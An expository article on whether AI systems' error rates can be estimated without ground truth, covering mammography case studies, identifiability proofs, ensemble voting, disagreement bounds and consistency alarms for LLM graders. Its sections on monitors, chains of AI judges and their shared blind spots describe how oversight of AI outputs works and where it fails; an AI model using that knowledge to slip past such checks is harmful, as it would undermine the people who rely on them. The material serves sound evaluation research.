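# Can an AI system estimate its own error rate without ground truth? Methods, limits and use in safety engineering

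## Ground truth, error rates and the question of self-measurement

The error rate of an AI system is the share of its answers that are wrong. Evaluators usually measure it by comparing the system's answers with the correct ones, known as the ground truth. For many deployed systems, the correct answers are not yet known or never will be. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have looked for ways to estimate the error rate without ground truth, for instance from how often several systems agree. No such method works in every case, but some work well under particular conditions.

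In breast cancer screening, ground truth can take months to arrive. In March 2024 Johns Hopkins introduced Transpara, a commercial program that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 98 and sorts it into low, intermediate or elevated risk. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, checked it on 24,427 examinations. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but no test can confirm its absence, so they counted an examination as cancer-free if no diagnosis followed within a year. Eighteen cancers were diagnosed after a screening that had found nothing, at a median of 239 days and in one case after 328. The program had rated eight of those eighteen examinations low risk, and nobody could have counted these as errors on the day of the scan.

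The delay before ground truth arrives varies by application. A Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography screening enrolled its last participant in December 2022, followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed, and published the count in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Kopanitsa studied four hospital systems whose labels took from a day (transfers to intensive care) to eight weeks (confirmed diagnoses) to arrive (*Validation is not enough*, 2026). Solozobov calls the gap between a decision and its label the "blind period", and finds it in fraud detection and credit scoring too (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026).

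Some predictions can't be checked because the true outcome is never observed. A lender eventually learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have. According to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), testing a credit model only on accepted applicants overstates its performance. An example adapted from Mansouri's *Hidden Tails* (2026) illustrates the problem. Suppose a lender sees outcomes for a quarter of all applicants, and half of those defaulted. A model that predicts repayment for everybody is wrong on 12.5% of applicants if all the others would have repaid, and on 87.5% if none would have. Collecting more records in the same way would not narrow that range. Acting on a prediction can also prevent its outcome from being observed, as when a bank blocks a suspicious payment and never finds out whether it was honest. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems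 in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found 15 that reported missing ground truth as a problem.

### One batch of 100 items

A classifier assigns each item one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose a classifier labels each of 100 items *a* or *b*, and suppose for now that we have the ground truth.

| | True label *a* | True label *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
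| Classifier answers *a* | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Classifier answers *b* | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The classifier is wrong on 4 + 8 = 12 items, so its error rate is 12%. The prevalence of *a*, meaning the share of items that truly have that label, is 20%. Label accuracy is the share of items with one particular true label that the classifier gets right: 16 of 20, or 80%, on *a*, and 72 of 80, or 90%, on *b*. If $p$ is the prevalence of *a*, and $A$ and $B$ are the two label accuracies, then

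$$\text{error rate} = p(1-A) + (1-p)(1-B) = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.12.$$

The error rate alone can mislead when one label is rare. Among the 19,287 Johns Hopkins patients with no earlier breast surgery or biopsy clip, 164 had cancer. If only an elevated score counts as positive, the figures Ambinder and colleagues report give an error rate of about 3.1%, but the errors include 83 of the 164 cancers. A program that labeled every mammogram healthy would have an error rate under 1%. Most methods for working without labels therefore try to estimate prevalence and the accuracy on each label, not just the overall error rate.

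Without the ground truth, an engineer sees only the right-hand column of the table: 24 answers of *a* and 76 of *b*. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference*, call such figures observables, and write out how they depend on the hidden ones. For the share of *a* answers, $f_a$, the relation is

$$f_a = pA + (1-p)(1-B) = 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24.$$

The equation has one known number on the left and three unknown ones on the right. The same 24 and 76 would appear if all of the classifier's answers were correct or if all of them were wrong.

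More can be observed when there are more systems. Three classifiers that each answer *a* or *b* can produce eight patterns of votes, and *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses only eight running counters to record how often each occurs. With numerical predictions, one can observe the differences between them. If two range finders put an obstacle at 10.2 and 9.9 metres, their errors differ by 0.3 metres, whatever the true distance. Many classifiers also attach an observable confidence score to each answer, but checking whether answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten requires labels.

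### How many, which ones, and how often from now on

People who ask about a system's errors may want to know how many answers in the current batch are wrong, which ones are wrong, or how often the system will err in future. A label-free estimate, made without true labels for the batch, gives the number of wrong answers but does not necessarily identify them or predict the future error rate.

It is possible to estimate how many errors a batch contains without identifying them. The naive method takes the majority vote on each item as the correct answer and counts every dissenting vote as a mistake. In 2023 Corrada-Emmanuel developed an alternative that never decides the label of any item. It treats the items with each voting pattern as a mixture of unknown numbers of true *a*'s and true *b*'s, and solves for the totals. For the batch above, an engineer might learn from such an estimate that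 about 4 of the 76 *b* answers are wrong, but someone would still have to go through the 76 to find them.

Conversely, a method can improve individual answers without giving a trustworthy count of errors. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) put 1,560 questions to nine small language models, estimated each model's reliability from patterns of agreement alone, and used those estimates to weight the models' answers. The weighted answers were right 76.9% of the time, two percentage points better than the best single model. Yet they warn that the estimated reliabilities belong to their simplified statistical model and "need not equal the experts' true probabilities of being correct".

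An error count for a whole batch also hides differences between subgroups. Across all the Johns Hopkins patients, about 3.4% of those without cancer received an elevated score. The rate was about 6% for those with earlier surgery or biopsy clips, who made up a fifth of the total, and 2.7% for the rest. An estimate of exactly 3.4% would have been correct overall but much too low for a radiologist reading the scans of that fifth.

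We can conclude very little about future error rates from the batch of 100. If the prevalence of *a* rises from 20% to 50% and the classifier stays the same, the formula above gives an error rate of 15% instead of 12%. Label accuracies can also change. Kopanitsa followed systems whose models nobody had altered and found that, within six months of deployment, their predicted risks matched actual frequencies less well, on average, than they had in validation. Using today's error rate for next month therefore requires a reason, beyond a count of today's errors, to think that the items and the system will stay much the same.

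### What "self" can mean

Talk of a machine measuring its own errors covers at least three arrangements, and they differ in where the evidence comes from.

The simplest method estimates a model's error rate from its own output, usually its confidence scores. This takes little computation and needs no second system, but whatever makes the answers wrong can also distort the confidence scores. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) identifies this as a limitation shared by existing accuracy estimators, which become less reliable when the incoming data change, and proposes using a second, more general model as an outside reference.

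An ensemble is a group of systems that answer the same items. Here, as in Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues' 2020 work, "self-assessment" means estimating each member's error rate from the group's votes, without trusting any member in advance. The votes are better evidence than a single model's answers because members can contradict one another, but this evidence weakens the more they make the same mistakes.

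In the last arrangement, the monitor is part of a larger machine. *Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Zahrebelski and Pantridge, 2019) describes a self-driving car in which many cheap, imprecise sensors check one expensive, precise sensor. No component measures itself, though in a sense the car as a whole does. Hospitals could use a similar arrangement. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* pairs an ensemble with a program that looks for bleeding in the brain, mainly to tell doctors how far to trust each result.

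The car in the 2019 example has to tell a failing part from a changed road, and the batch of 100 shows why that is hard. Suppose the number of *a* answers rises from 24 to 35. The prevalence of *a* may have risen from 20% to 36% while the classifier's accuracy stayed the same, or its accuracy on *b* may have dropped from 90% to 76% while prevalence stayed the same. Either change would produce about 35 *a* answers. A monitor could distinguish the two if its own error rate were known, but that rate would have to be measured too. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) calls this problem "infinite monitoring chains".

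### Three supplies of labels

How much of this matters in practice depends on what labels an engineer can get, and "without ground truth" covers some quite different situations.

Sometimes there are no labels and never will be. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues studied four systems that assign anonymous identities to people who see online advertisements. Nobody knew who the people were, so no later check could settle which system was right. The researchers had only the systems' outputs and some assumption about their errors to work with.

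More often, developers have old labels, typically from the data they used to train and test the model. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes a method that uses such labels. It summarises how a model behaves on its training data and on a new unlabelled batch, then uses the difference to predict the model's accuracy on the batch. The risk with old labels is that the model may have learned the test answers. Talwar's *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (2026) proved that if an evaluator sees only a model's outputs on a test set that may have leaked into training, accurate evaluation is possible only when a small number of distinct inputs make up nearly all the traffic. That could be true of a transit agency's chatbot, where people keep asking the price of a monthly pass, but it is not true of most open-ended uses.

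Sometimes one can get a few labels right away. When a program reports "normal" chest X-rays on its own, there is no longer a radiologist's report to compare with its output, so *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. Even a small sample is useful. If the true error rate is 12%, 100 randomly chosen items give an estimate that is usually within about 6 percentage points of it, and 400 items halve that margin. In simulations, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that labelling a tenth of the items removed nearly all the bias from the estimates, while a method that used no labels overestimated prevalence by 21 and 30 percentage points in the two hardest settings.

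A few labels are less effective when errors are rare, which is one reason to estimate error rates without them. Among the Johns Hopkins patients without surgery or clips, 12,324 examinations received a low score, and 13 of those were of women with cancer. A random sample of 1,000 low-scored mammograms would contain about one such case, too few to estimate the error rate reliably. A radiologist who re-read the sample could also provide only a second opinion, because the diagnosis arrives eight months later.

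### Counting errors without a theory of them

Most earlier methods that work without labels, from Dawid and Skene's 1979 study of doctors onwards, fit a probability model of how each judge makes errors. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues objected in 2019 that such methods assume a family of probability distributions for the errors, and in 2020 that they depend on settings nobody can check without the ground truth. They call their own approach non-parametric because it estimates how many errors a particular sample contains without modelling the process that produced them. They compare it to HyperLogLog, an algorithm that estimates how many distinct values have appeared in a stream of data without storing the values.

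The 2020 algebraic method for classifiers assumes that their errors in the sample are close to independent, meaning that among items with the same true label, the errors coincide about as often as chance predicts. It does not model where the errors come from. One advantage is that the algebra can return an impossible answer, such as an accuracy above 100%, which shows that the assumption was false, whereas a fitted model would always return its best fit.

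However, the method does not predict future error rates or explain why they change. If the error rate was 12% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday, a non-parametric estimate may get both figures right, but an engineer would still not know whether a camera lens had been scratched or what to expect on Wednesday. The estimate may be enough for an alarm, but it clearly isn't enough for deciding whether to keep a system in service for another year.

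Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues argue that the self-assessment problem has no general solution, but that a solution is possible and useful in engineering settings where designers can keep the classifiers' errors nearly independent and know something more, such as that most of the classifiers perform better than chance.

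## Why no method works in every case

The case of a single classifier proves that no method can always recover an error rate without ground truth. The classifier's share of *a* answers is $f_a = pA + (1-p)(1-B)$, where $p$ is the prevalence of *a*, and $A$ and $B$ are the classifier's accuracies on the two labels. An engineer without labels knows only $f_a$. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues picture the solutions as a surface in the three-dimensional space of $p$, $A$ and $B$. The true values are a point on that surface, but the equation doesn't determine which one.

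A classifier's answers alone are consistent with every possible error rate. Suppose a classifier answers *a* on 40 items out of 100 and *b* on the other 60. For any whole number $k$ from 0 to 100, we can write an answer key that contradicts the classifier on $k$ items and agrees with it on the rest. Under that key the error rate is $k$%, and nothing the engineer has seen conflicts with it.

The argument assumes that the engineer sees only the classifier's answers and that any answer key is possible. Avoiding its conclusion requires either giving the engineer more information or ruling out some answer keys. More information alone is not enough unless it includes true labels for the batch itself.

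Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. The error rate here is not identifiable, and a larger sample does not solve this problem, although it does reduce sampling error. If the classifier answered *a* on 40,000 of 100,000 items, the error rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

Averaging over the possible answer keys doesn't help either, because it gives an error rate of 50% for every classifier, including one that is always right. There are $2^{100}$ possible keys for 100 two-choice items, and under nearly all of them the error rate is close to 50%. Averaging this way treats all keys as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the classifier's answers are unrelated to the truth.

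### More classifiers

The natural remedy is to add one or more classifiers. If $N$ classifiers each answer *a* or *b*, there are $2^N$ possible patterns of votes. The shares of the patterns add up to 1, so the engineer observes $2^N - 1$ independent numbers.

The number of unknowns grows faster. They include the prevalence and two accuracies for each classifier. If the classifiers' errors can be correlated, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also need, for each true label, a number for the correlation within each pair of classifiers, each group of three, and so on. For $N$ classifiers, the total is $2^{N+1} - 1$ unknowns.

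| Classifiers | Independent equations | Prevalence and accuracies | Numbers describing shared errors | All unknowns | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 8 |

With ten classifiers there are 1,023 equations and 2,047 unknowns. (The third row also shows why independent errors are so useful: without the eight numbers for shared errors, three classifiers have seven equations and seven unknowns.)

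Counting equations is not quite a proof, because a system with too few equations can still have a single solution. For example, $x^2 + y^2 = 0$ is one equation in two unknowns and has only one real solution. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call their own count "naive" and support it with a formal algebraic argument. An example shows the result more directly. Suppose three classifiers all answer *a* on 30 items. The number of true *a*'s among those items could be anything from 0 to 30, and the votes would be the same. This holds separately for each of the $2^N$ vote patterns, so the votes do not determine $2^N$ of the numbers, which equals the shortfall in the table. Adding another classifier splits every pattern in two, and the number of true *a*'s in each half is still unknown.

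Votes from several classifiers rule out some combinations of error rates, because two classifiers that disagree about an item cannot both be right. But any single classifier's error rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because its answers could be all right or all wrong. Numerical predictors have a similar problem, because adding the same error to all their predictions leaves the differences between them unchanged.

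### Swapping the labels

A further ambiguity remains even when there are as many equations as unknowns. Swapping every *a* and *b* in an answer key leaves the votes unchanged, but the prevalence of *a* becomes $1-p$, the accuracy on *a* becomes $1-B$, the accuracy on *b* becomes $1-A$, and an error rate of 12% becomes 88%.

In the earlier batch of 100, which had 20 true *a*'s, the classifier answered *a* 24 times. A classifier with 10% accuracy on *a* and 20% on *b* would also answer *a* 24 times in a batch of 100 with 80 true *a*'s.

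Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues met this ambiguity when they tested three classifiers on the standard benchmark twonorm. Their equations, which treat the classifiers' errors as independent, had two solutions. In one, the classifiers' accuracies on the first label were 86% to 89%, and in the other they were 12% to 13%. They chose the higher figures because three well-designed classifiers are more likely to be all working than all failing. They compare this to error correction in computers, where one flipped bit and seven flipped bits might both explain the received data, and the computer assumes that only one flipped.

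To choose between the two answer keys, the engineer needs an assumption that is true under one and false under the other, such as that most of the classifiers do better than chance, or that *a* is the rare label. Assuming that the errors are independent or that all the classifiers are equally accurate doesn't help, because if either assumption is true under one key, it is also true under the swapped key. Nobody can test a useful assumption from the votes, because the votes are the same under both keys.

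### Two worlds with the same data

Developers usually have old labelled data too, but it isn't enough to determine the error rate on new inputs. Two worlds could have the same old labelled data, the same new inputs, and the same answers and confidence scores from the classifier, and differ only in the true labels of the new inputs. Any rule that doesn't use those labels has the same information in both worlds, so it reports the same error rate. If the true rate is 10% in one world and 40% in the other, a report of 10% is 30 percentage points off in the second. A report of 25% minimises the worst-case error, but it is still 15 points off in both. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help, because its reports would still follow the same distribution in both worlds.

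An engineer can identify a system's error rate without new labels only if their assumptions rule out two worlds that would produce the same data but different error rates. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, considered an engineer who knows exactly how inputs and labels went together in the old data and how often each input now occurs, but has no new labels. They proved that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the engineer's assumptions also fix how likely each label is for each new input. The proof supposes that the assumptions allow two worlds that differ in how likely the labels *a* and *b* are for some inputs. A classifier that answers *b* wherever *a* is likelier in the first world than in the second, and *a* wherever *a* is less likely, has a higher error rate in the first world,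 even though the engineer's data are the same in both.

The theorem is about arbitrary classifiers, but a particular classifier may make the same number of errors in both worlds. Suppose it is wrong about item 1 and right about item 2 in one world, and right about item 1 and wrong about item 2 in the other. Nobody can tell which answer is wrong, but there is one error in either case. The theorem therefore does not rule out counting errors without identifying them, but any such count depends on some assumption about the classifier or the data.

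Researchers often assume one of two kinds of change. Under label shift, some labels become more common but the inputs that go with each label stay the same, as when a disease spreads but looks no different on a scan. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common but each input keeps the same chance of having each label. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example answers *a* whenever an image has a dark spot, and no other feature of the image matters. The batch with 20 true *a*'s had 24 images with spots, and later batches have 45 and then 66.

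| Assumption | What stays the same | Error rate with 45 spots | Error rate with 66 spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The classifier is right on 80% of true *a*'s and 90% of true *b*'s | 15% | 18% |
| Covariate shift | Two-thirds of images with spots, and 1 in 19 of the others, are truly *a* | 18% | 24% |

The unlabelled images don't show which row is right. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can work for every kind of shift. Their further claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier in their own example of this kind is too strong. If both labels start out equally common and the classifier is 80% accurate on each, its error rate is 20% under either assumption. But their conclusion needs only one classifier whose two error rates differ.

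The assumption of covariate shift can also hold without ruling out any labelling of the new inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) places old inputs at the odd-numbered points of a very fine grid and new inputs at the even-numbered points. Every old input is labelled 0. The new inputs are all labelled 1 in one scenario and all labelled 0 in the other. No input occurs in both the old and the new data, so no input has changed its label, and the assumption holds in both scenarios. The old and new inputs also look almost identical as groups.

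Ben-David and colleagues studied how to learn a good classifier, and they proved that any learning method can have an error rate of at least 50% in one of the two worlds. Their construction also applies to estimating error rates, because a classifier that is wrong on 10% of the new inputs in one world is wrong on 90% in the other. Garg and colleagues treat covariate shift as sufficient only when every new input could also have occurred in the old data and the engineer knows the old probabilities exactly. The same photograph hardly ever occurs twice, so an engineer working with photographs also has to assume that similar photographs have similar labels.

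A cautious designer might have the system hedge by listing several plausible labels for each item. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved that hedging without new labels can produce many false alarms. In a rough version of their construction, 100 of 1,000 X-rays come from a new scanner, and 100 of the other 900 show a fracture. In the first world none of the new scanner's images shows a fracture, and in the second they all do. A rule that must list "fracture" for 90% of fractures has to list it for 180 of the 200 fractures in the second world, including at least 80 of the new scanner's images. Without labels to tell the two worlds apart, the rule will list "fracture" equally often in the first world, where those 80 or more are all false alarms. More unlabelled X-rays would not help, but labels for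 a few of the new scanner's images would.

The same reasoning applies to a model that assesses its own answers. Suppose a language model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence. Whether 90 of them are right or only 60, the answers, the confidence scores and anything the model writes when asked to check its work could be the same. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) uses this argument to show that no estimate of a model's calibration error can be reliable in every case without labels, and extends it to a second language model that judges the first by reading the questions and answers.

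Extending the theorem to judges needs more care. When a judge that can do arithmetic checks a sum, there is no second world in which the correct answer is different. A knowledgeable judge in effect supplies labels, and someone has to measure its error rate too. The theorem concerns calibration in the worst case, so it does not establish Wang's claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information". When Wang tested three models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, answers given with higher confidence were more often correct.

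### What the proofs leave open

The proofs rule out a method that gives the right error rate in every case, but it is still possible to put bounds on the error rate. Suppose the engineer with 40 answers of *a* and 60 of *b* knows from another source that exactly 20 items are truly *a*. At least 20 of the *a* answers must then be wrong. At worst, all 40 are wrong and the 20 true *a*'s are among the *b* answers, which makes 60 errors. The error rate is therefore between 20% and 60%. This range is wide, but it is enough to reject a supplier's claim of 10%.

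Alarms are possible because some claims about accuracy conflict with the observed votes whatever the true labels are. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. According to *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023), an evaluator without an answer key can show that an evaluation is logically consistent but not that it is correct. A group of classifiers that all make the same mistakes will never set off an alarm that depends on disagreement.

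Narrowing the possible error rates to a single figure requires an added assumption. For three classifiers, it can be enough to assume that their errors are independent and that they are more accurate than chance. For one classifier with good labels for old data, it can be enough to assume label shift. Han and colleagues accept that guarantees without labels are possible under such assumptions, and say that their own result applies when nothing links the old data to the new.

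### Are real conditions that bad?

All of these proofs allow answer keys that no engineer would consider realistic. Nobody chooses the true labels to make a classifier fail, and one that was right 98% of the time in testing is unlikely to be wrong 88% of the time the next day. Garg and colleagues' experiments lend some support to this objection. The paper containing their impossibility proof also introduced a method that predicts accuracy on new data from confidence scores. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

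The proofs show only that failures are possible, not that they are common, so the objection is correct on that point. But "real conditions are not adversarial" is a vague assumption too, because it rules out some answer keys and keeps others without saying which. An engineer can't get a number from it until someone specifies how far the true answers can differ from the classifier's.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on an existing method that trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The method makes a precise assumption, that moving from old data to new raises the classifier's error rate by no more than it raises the rate of disagreement with the critic. Suppose the classifier had an error rate of 5% on old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old items and 22% of new ones. Disagreement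 has risen by 20 percentage points, so the error rate on new data is at most about 25%, plus a margin for sampling. Mishra and Liu justify the assumption by observing that true labels are not chosen adversarially. An engineer could also check it against earlier changes in the data for which labels have since arrived.

Such checks are worth making because bad cases arise even without an adversary. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found that 60% of two language models' wrong answers to financial questions stayed largely the same when the questions were altered, and that the two models shared such errors 3.54 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Han and colleagues used thresholds calculated from old data to build lists of labels that were supposed to include the right one 90% of the time, and tested them on six changes of data.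 In five of the six, the lists included the right label 84% to 98% of the time. In the sixth, recordings of human actions from a different sensor, they included it only 50% of the time, and almost never for the worst class. The thresholds did not indicate in advance which case would go wrong. In some applications, such as fraud detection, people do choose inputs to make the classifier fail.

Talwar distinguishes between strong and weak evaluators. A strong evaluator gives an upper limit on the error rate that holds for any data. A weak evaluator's limit depends on an assumption about the data, so when it rates a model as accurate, either the model is accurate or the assumption is false. A label-free method that estimates the error rate as a single figure is a weak evaluator. If the estimate is 5%, the engineer should record the assumption beside it and, if labels can be obtained, have someone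 label a random sample. Fifteen errors in a sample of 100 would mean that the assumption was almost certainly false.

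## What disagreement proves without any assumption

Using a second AI system to check the first one's answers when nobody has time to do so starts one of the "infinite monitoring chains" mentioned earlier, because the second system's error rate has to be measured too. If a company asks one language model to grade another's essays, for example, it also has to measure how often the grader is wrong. *LaajMeter* (2025), which presents a framework for testing such graders, argues that using another language model "merely shifts the problem up a level".

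More layers might still help if the judges at each layer made different mistakes. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that grade other models' grading, finds that these models share biases and that extra layers mostly check for internal consistency, not truth. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a chain of judges can even amplify a shared bias, such as a preference for fluent answers over accurate ones. The usual way to end the chain is to compare the judges with human experts, but the engineer often has none available.

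Corrada-Emmanuel proposes using arithmetic to end the chain of judges. He observes that judging gets simpler further up the chain. A language model may write a long essay, but a judge that compares two essays only has to answer "first", "second" or "tie", so it is a classifier with three labels. An engineer can count the answers of several such judges and work out which combinations of accuracies are possible, whatever the essays are about. The method assumes that each item has one correct answer among the available labels, but it assumes nothing about how the judges make mistakes.

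### At most one of two conflicting answers is right

If two classifiers give different answers to an item, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose they disagree on a share $d$ of the items, and their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$. Then

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge d,$$

and at least one of the classifiers has an error rate of $d/2$ or more. With only two labels, exactly one of them is wrong on each item where they disagree, so $e_1 + e_2 = d + 2s$, where $s$ is the share of items that both get wrong. The engineer can observe $d$ but not $s$. Disagreement therefore puts a floor under the errors, but agreement never puts a ceiling on them. If $d$ is zero, both classifiers may be always right or always wrong.

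Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, had three language models grade a fourth model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. Two of the graders, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, disagreed on 209 answers, or 74%. Even without the true answers, this shows that their error rates added up to at least 74%, so at least one of them had misgraded at least 37% of the answers. Comparison with the true answers showed that Mistral Large had misgraded 75% and GPT-4 Turbo 17%, a total of 93% before rounding. The total was higher than the 74% minimum because both had misgraded the same 26 answers, and these did not count as disagreements.

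Knowing one of the two error rates makes disagreement much more informative. Suppose an audit had found GPT-4 Turbo's 49 errors but nobody had checked Mistral Large. Whenever Mistral Large is wrong, either GPT-4 Turbo is wrong too or the two disagree, so Mistral Large has at most 49 + 209 = 258 errors. It has at least 209 − 49 = 160, because GPT-4 Turbo is wrong in at most 49 of the disagreements and Mistral Large must be wrong in the rest. Its error rate is therefore between 57% and 92%.

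Machine-learning researchers have used disagreement this way since at least 2004, when Madani, Pennock and Flake published *Co-Validation*. They trained two classifiers by the same method on separate halves of a training set, and used their disagreement to set a lower bound on the method's average error rate. When the two training sets are independent random samples, this bound is slightly higher than the basic one. For example, if the classifiers disagree on 32% of items, the average error rate is at least 20%, not 16%. The bound can still be far too low. In the extreme case the paper gives, a learning method always produces the same answer, so its classifiers never disagree, however often they are wrong. In the paper's experiments, though, disagreement did not tend to underestimate errors so severely.

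*Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) reports that when someone trains a neural network twice on the same data with different random seeds, the two versions disagree on new items at a rate remarkably close to their error rate. Logically, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. With two labels, the two rates match when each version shares half its errors with the other. An engineer who reads the disagreement rate as an error rate is therefore relying on an empirical regularity that may not hold for another system.

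A single system can also contradict itself. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after a felony was added to the criminal record. We can tell that something is wrong in both cases without knowing the correct evaluation or the just decision.

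Such contradictions reveal only part of a system's error. When a system gives two probabilities for the same event, their average error is at least half the gap between them. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, compared this minimum with the actual error on 1,000 small artificial problems for which they could calculate exact probabilities. They asked each of four systems for the probability of the same event in two different ways. In one problem the exact probability was 69%, and a commercial service called Jev reported 84% one way and 97% the other. Half the gap was 6.5 percentage points, but the actual average error was 21 points. Over all the problems, half the gap accounted for between 11% and 52% of the average error, depending on the system.

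The system that contradicted itself least was not the most accurate. Kev, an open model, had an average gap of 6 points between its two reports, compared with 19 for Jev, but its average error was 29 points, compared with 19 for Jev. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) acknowledges a similar limit for a broader set of consistency tests based on the axioms of rational choice. A model can pass all of them whatever its objective.

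### Which evaluations fit the votes

The disagreement bound uses only the share of items on which two classifiers differ. Corrada-Emmanuel asks more generally which evaluations of the classifiers are consistent with their answers.

For one classifier with two labels, *a* and *b*, an evaluation consists of three whole numbers: how many items are truly *a* ($Q_a$), how many of those the classifier got right ($r_a$), and how many of the true *b*'s it got right ($r_b$). A test of ten items has 286 possible evaluations, which is the number of ways to divide ten items among right *a*'s, wrong *a*'s, right *b*'s and wrong *b*'s.

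Now suppose the classifier answers *a* four times and *b* six times. It cannot have got more than four *a*'s or six *b*'s right, and these two inequalities leave 210 evaluations. There is also an equality. Every true *a* is either one of the classifier's correct *a* answers or one of its incorrect *b* answers, so

$$Q_a = r_a + (6 - r_b).$$

Once we choose $r_a$ and $r_b$, the equation fixes $Q_a$. There are five possible values of $r_a$, from 0 to 4, and seven of $r_b$, from 0 to 6, which leaves $5 \times 7 = 35$ evaluations. (Corrada-Emmanuel's paper also prints 285 and 235 in place of 286 and 210 at one point, but these are slips.)

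For example, the evaluation with seven true *a*'s, three correct *a* answers and one correct *b* answer satisfies the inequalities but is impossible. If only one of the six *b* answers is correct, the other five items are truly *a*, so the classifier can have got only two of the seven *a*'s right.

The 35 evaluations still include a perfect score and a score of zero, but one more fact can rule out most of them. If the engineer learns that six of the ten items are truly *a*, the equation becomes $r_a = r_b$, and only five evaluations remain. In larger tests, the equation rules out a larger proportion of the possible evaluations. A grader on the 281 arithmetic answers has almost 3.8 million, of which only 7,140 are consistent with Mistral Large's totals.

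### How a consistency alarm works

A consistency alarm goes off when no possible set of true answers would let all the judges meet a required accuracy. Suppose a second classifier labels the same ten items, answering *a* seven times and *b* three times, and the engineer requires both classifiers to be at least 70% accurate on each label.

1. Assume a number of true *a*'s, say six, which leaves four true *b*'s.
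2. List the evaluations of each classifier that fit both its answers and the assumed number. There are five for the first classifier and four for the second.
3. Check whether each list contains an evaluation that meets the requirement. The first classifier's doesn't, because it answered *a* only four times and so found at most 67% of the six *a*'s.
4. Repeat for every other number of true *a*'s from zero to ten. If none of them works, raise the alarm.

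The table gives the highest accuracies that are possible for each assumed number. The numbers it omits give worse results.

| Assumed true *a*'s | First classifier, on *a* and *b* | Second classifier, on *a* and *b* | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 80%, 100% | 100%, 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 67%, 100% | 100%, 75% | 67% |
| 7 | 57%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 57% |
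| 8 | 50%, 100% | 88%, 100% | 50% |

No row reaches 70%, so the alarm sounds, and at least one classifier has certainly failed the requirement. A 60% requirement would not have triggered the alarm, because the classifiers could meet it if there were five or six true *a*'s.

A simple calculation approximates where the alarm starts. A classifier that gets a share $x$ of the true *a*'s right must have answered *a* at least $xQ_a$ times. If both classifiers do so, $xQ_a$ is at most 4, the smaller of their two counts of *a*. Similarly, $x$ times the number of true *b*'s is at most 3. Adding the two gives $10x \le 7$, so the classifiers cannot both be more than 70% accurate on both labels. (The exact limit is 67% because the number of true *a*'s has to be a whole number.) For any number of classifiers and labels, the approximate limit is the sum of the smallest counts for each label, divided by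 the number of items.

Mistral Large marked 27 of the 281 arithmetic answers incorrect and 254 correct, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 incorrect and 47 correct. The smaller counts, 27 and 47, add up to 74, or 26% of the answers. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues required more than 50% accuracy on each label, and 26% is below that threshold, so the alarm went off. Both graders had in fact failed the requirement. Mistral Large had caught only 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo had accepted only 21 of the 44 right ones.

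Claude Haiku, the third model grading the answers, met the requirement. Pairing it with Mistral Large raised no alarm, even though Mistral Large had missed 89% of the wrong answers. The totals alone were consistent with only 50 of the 281 answers being wrong, in which case Mistral Large's 27 "incorrect" marks could have caught more than half of them.

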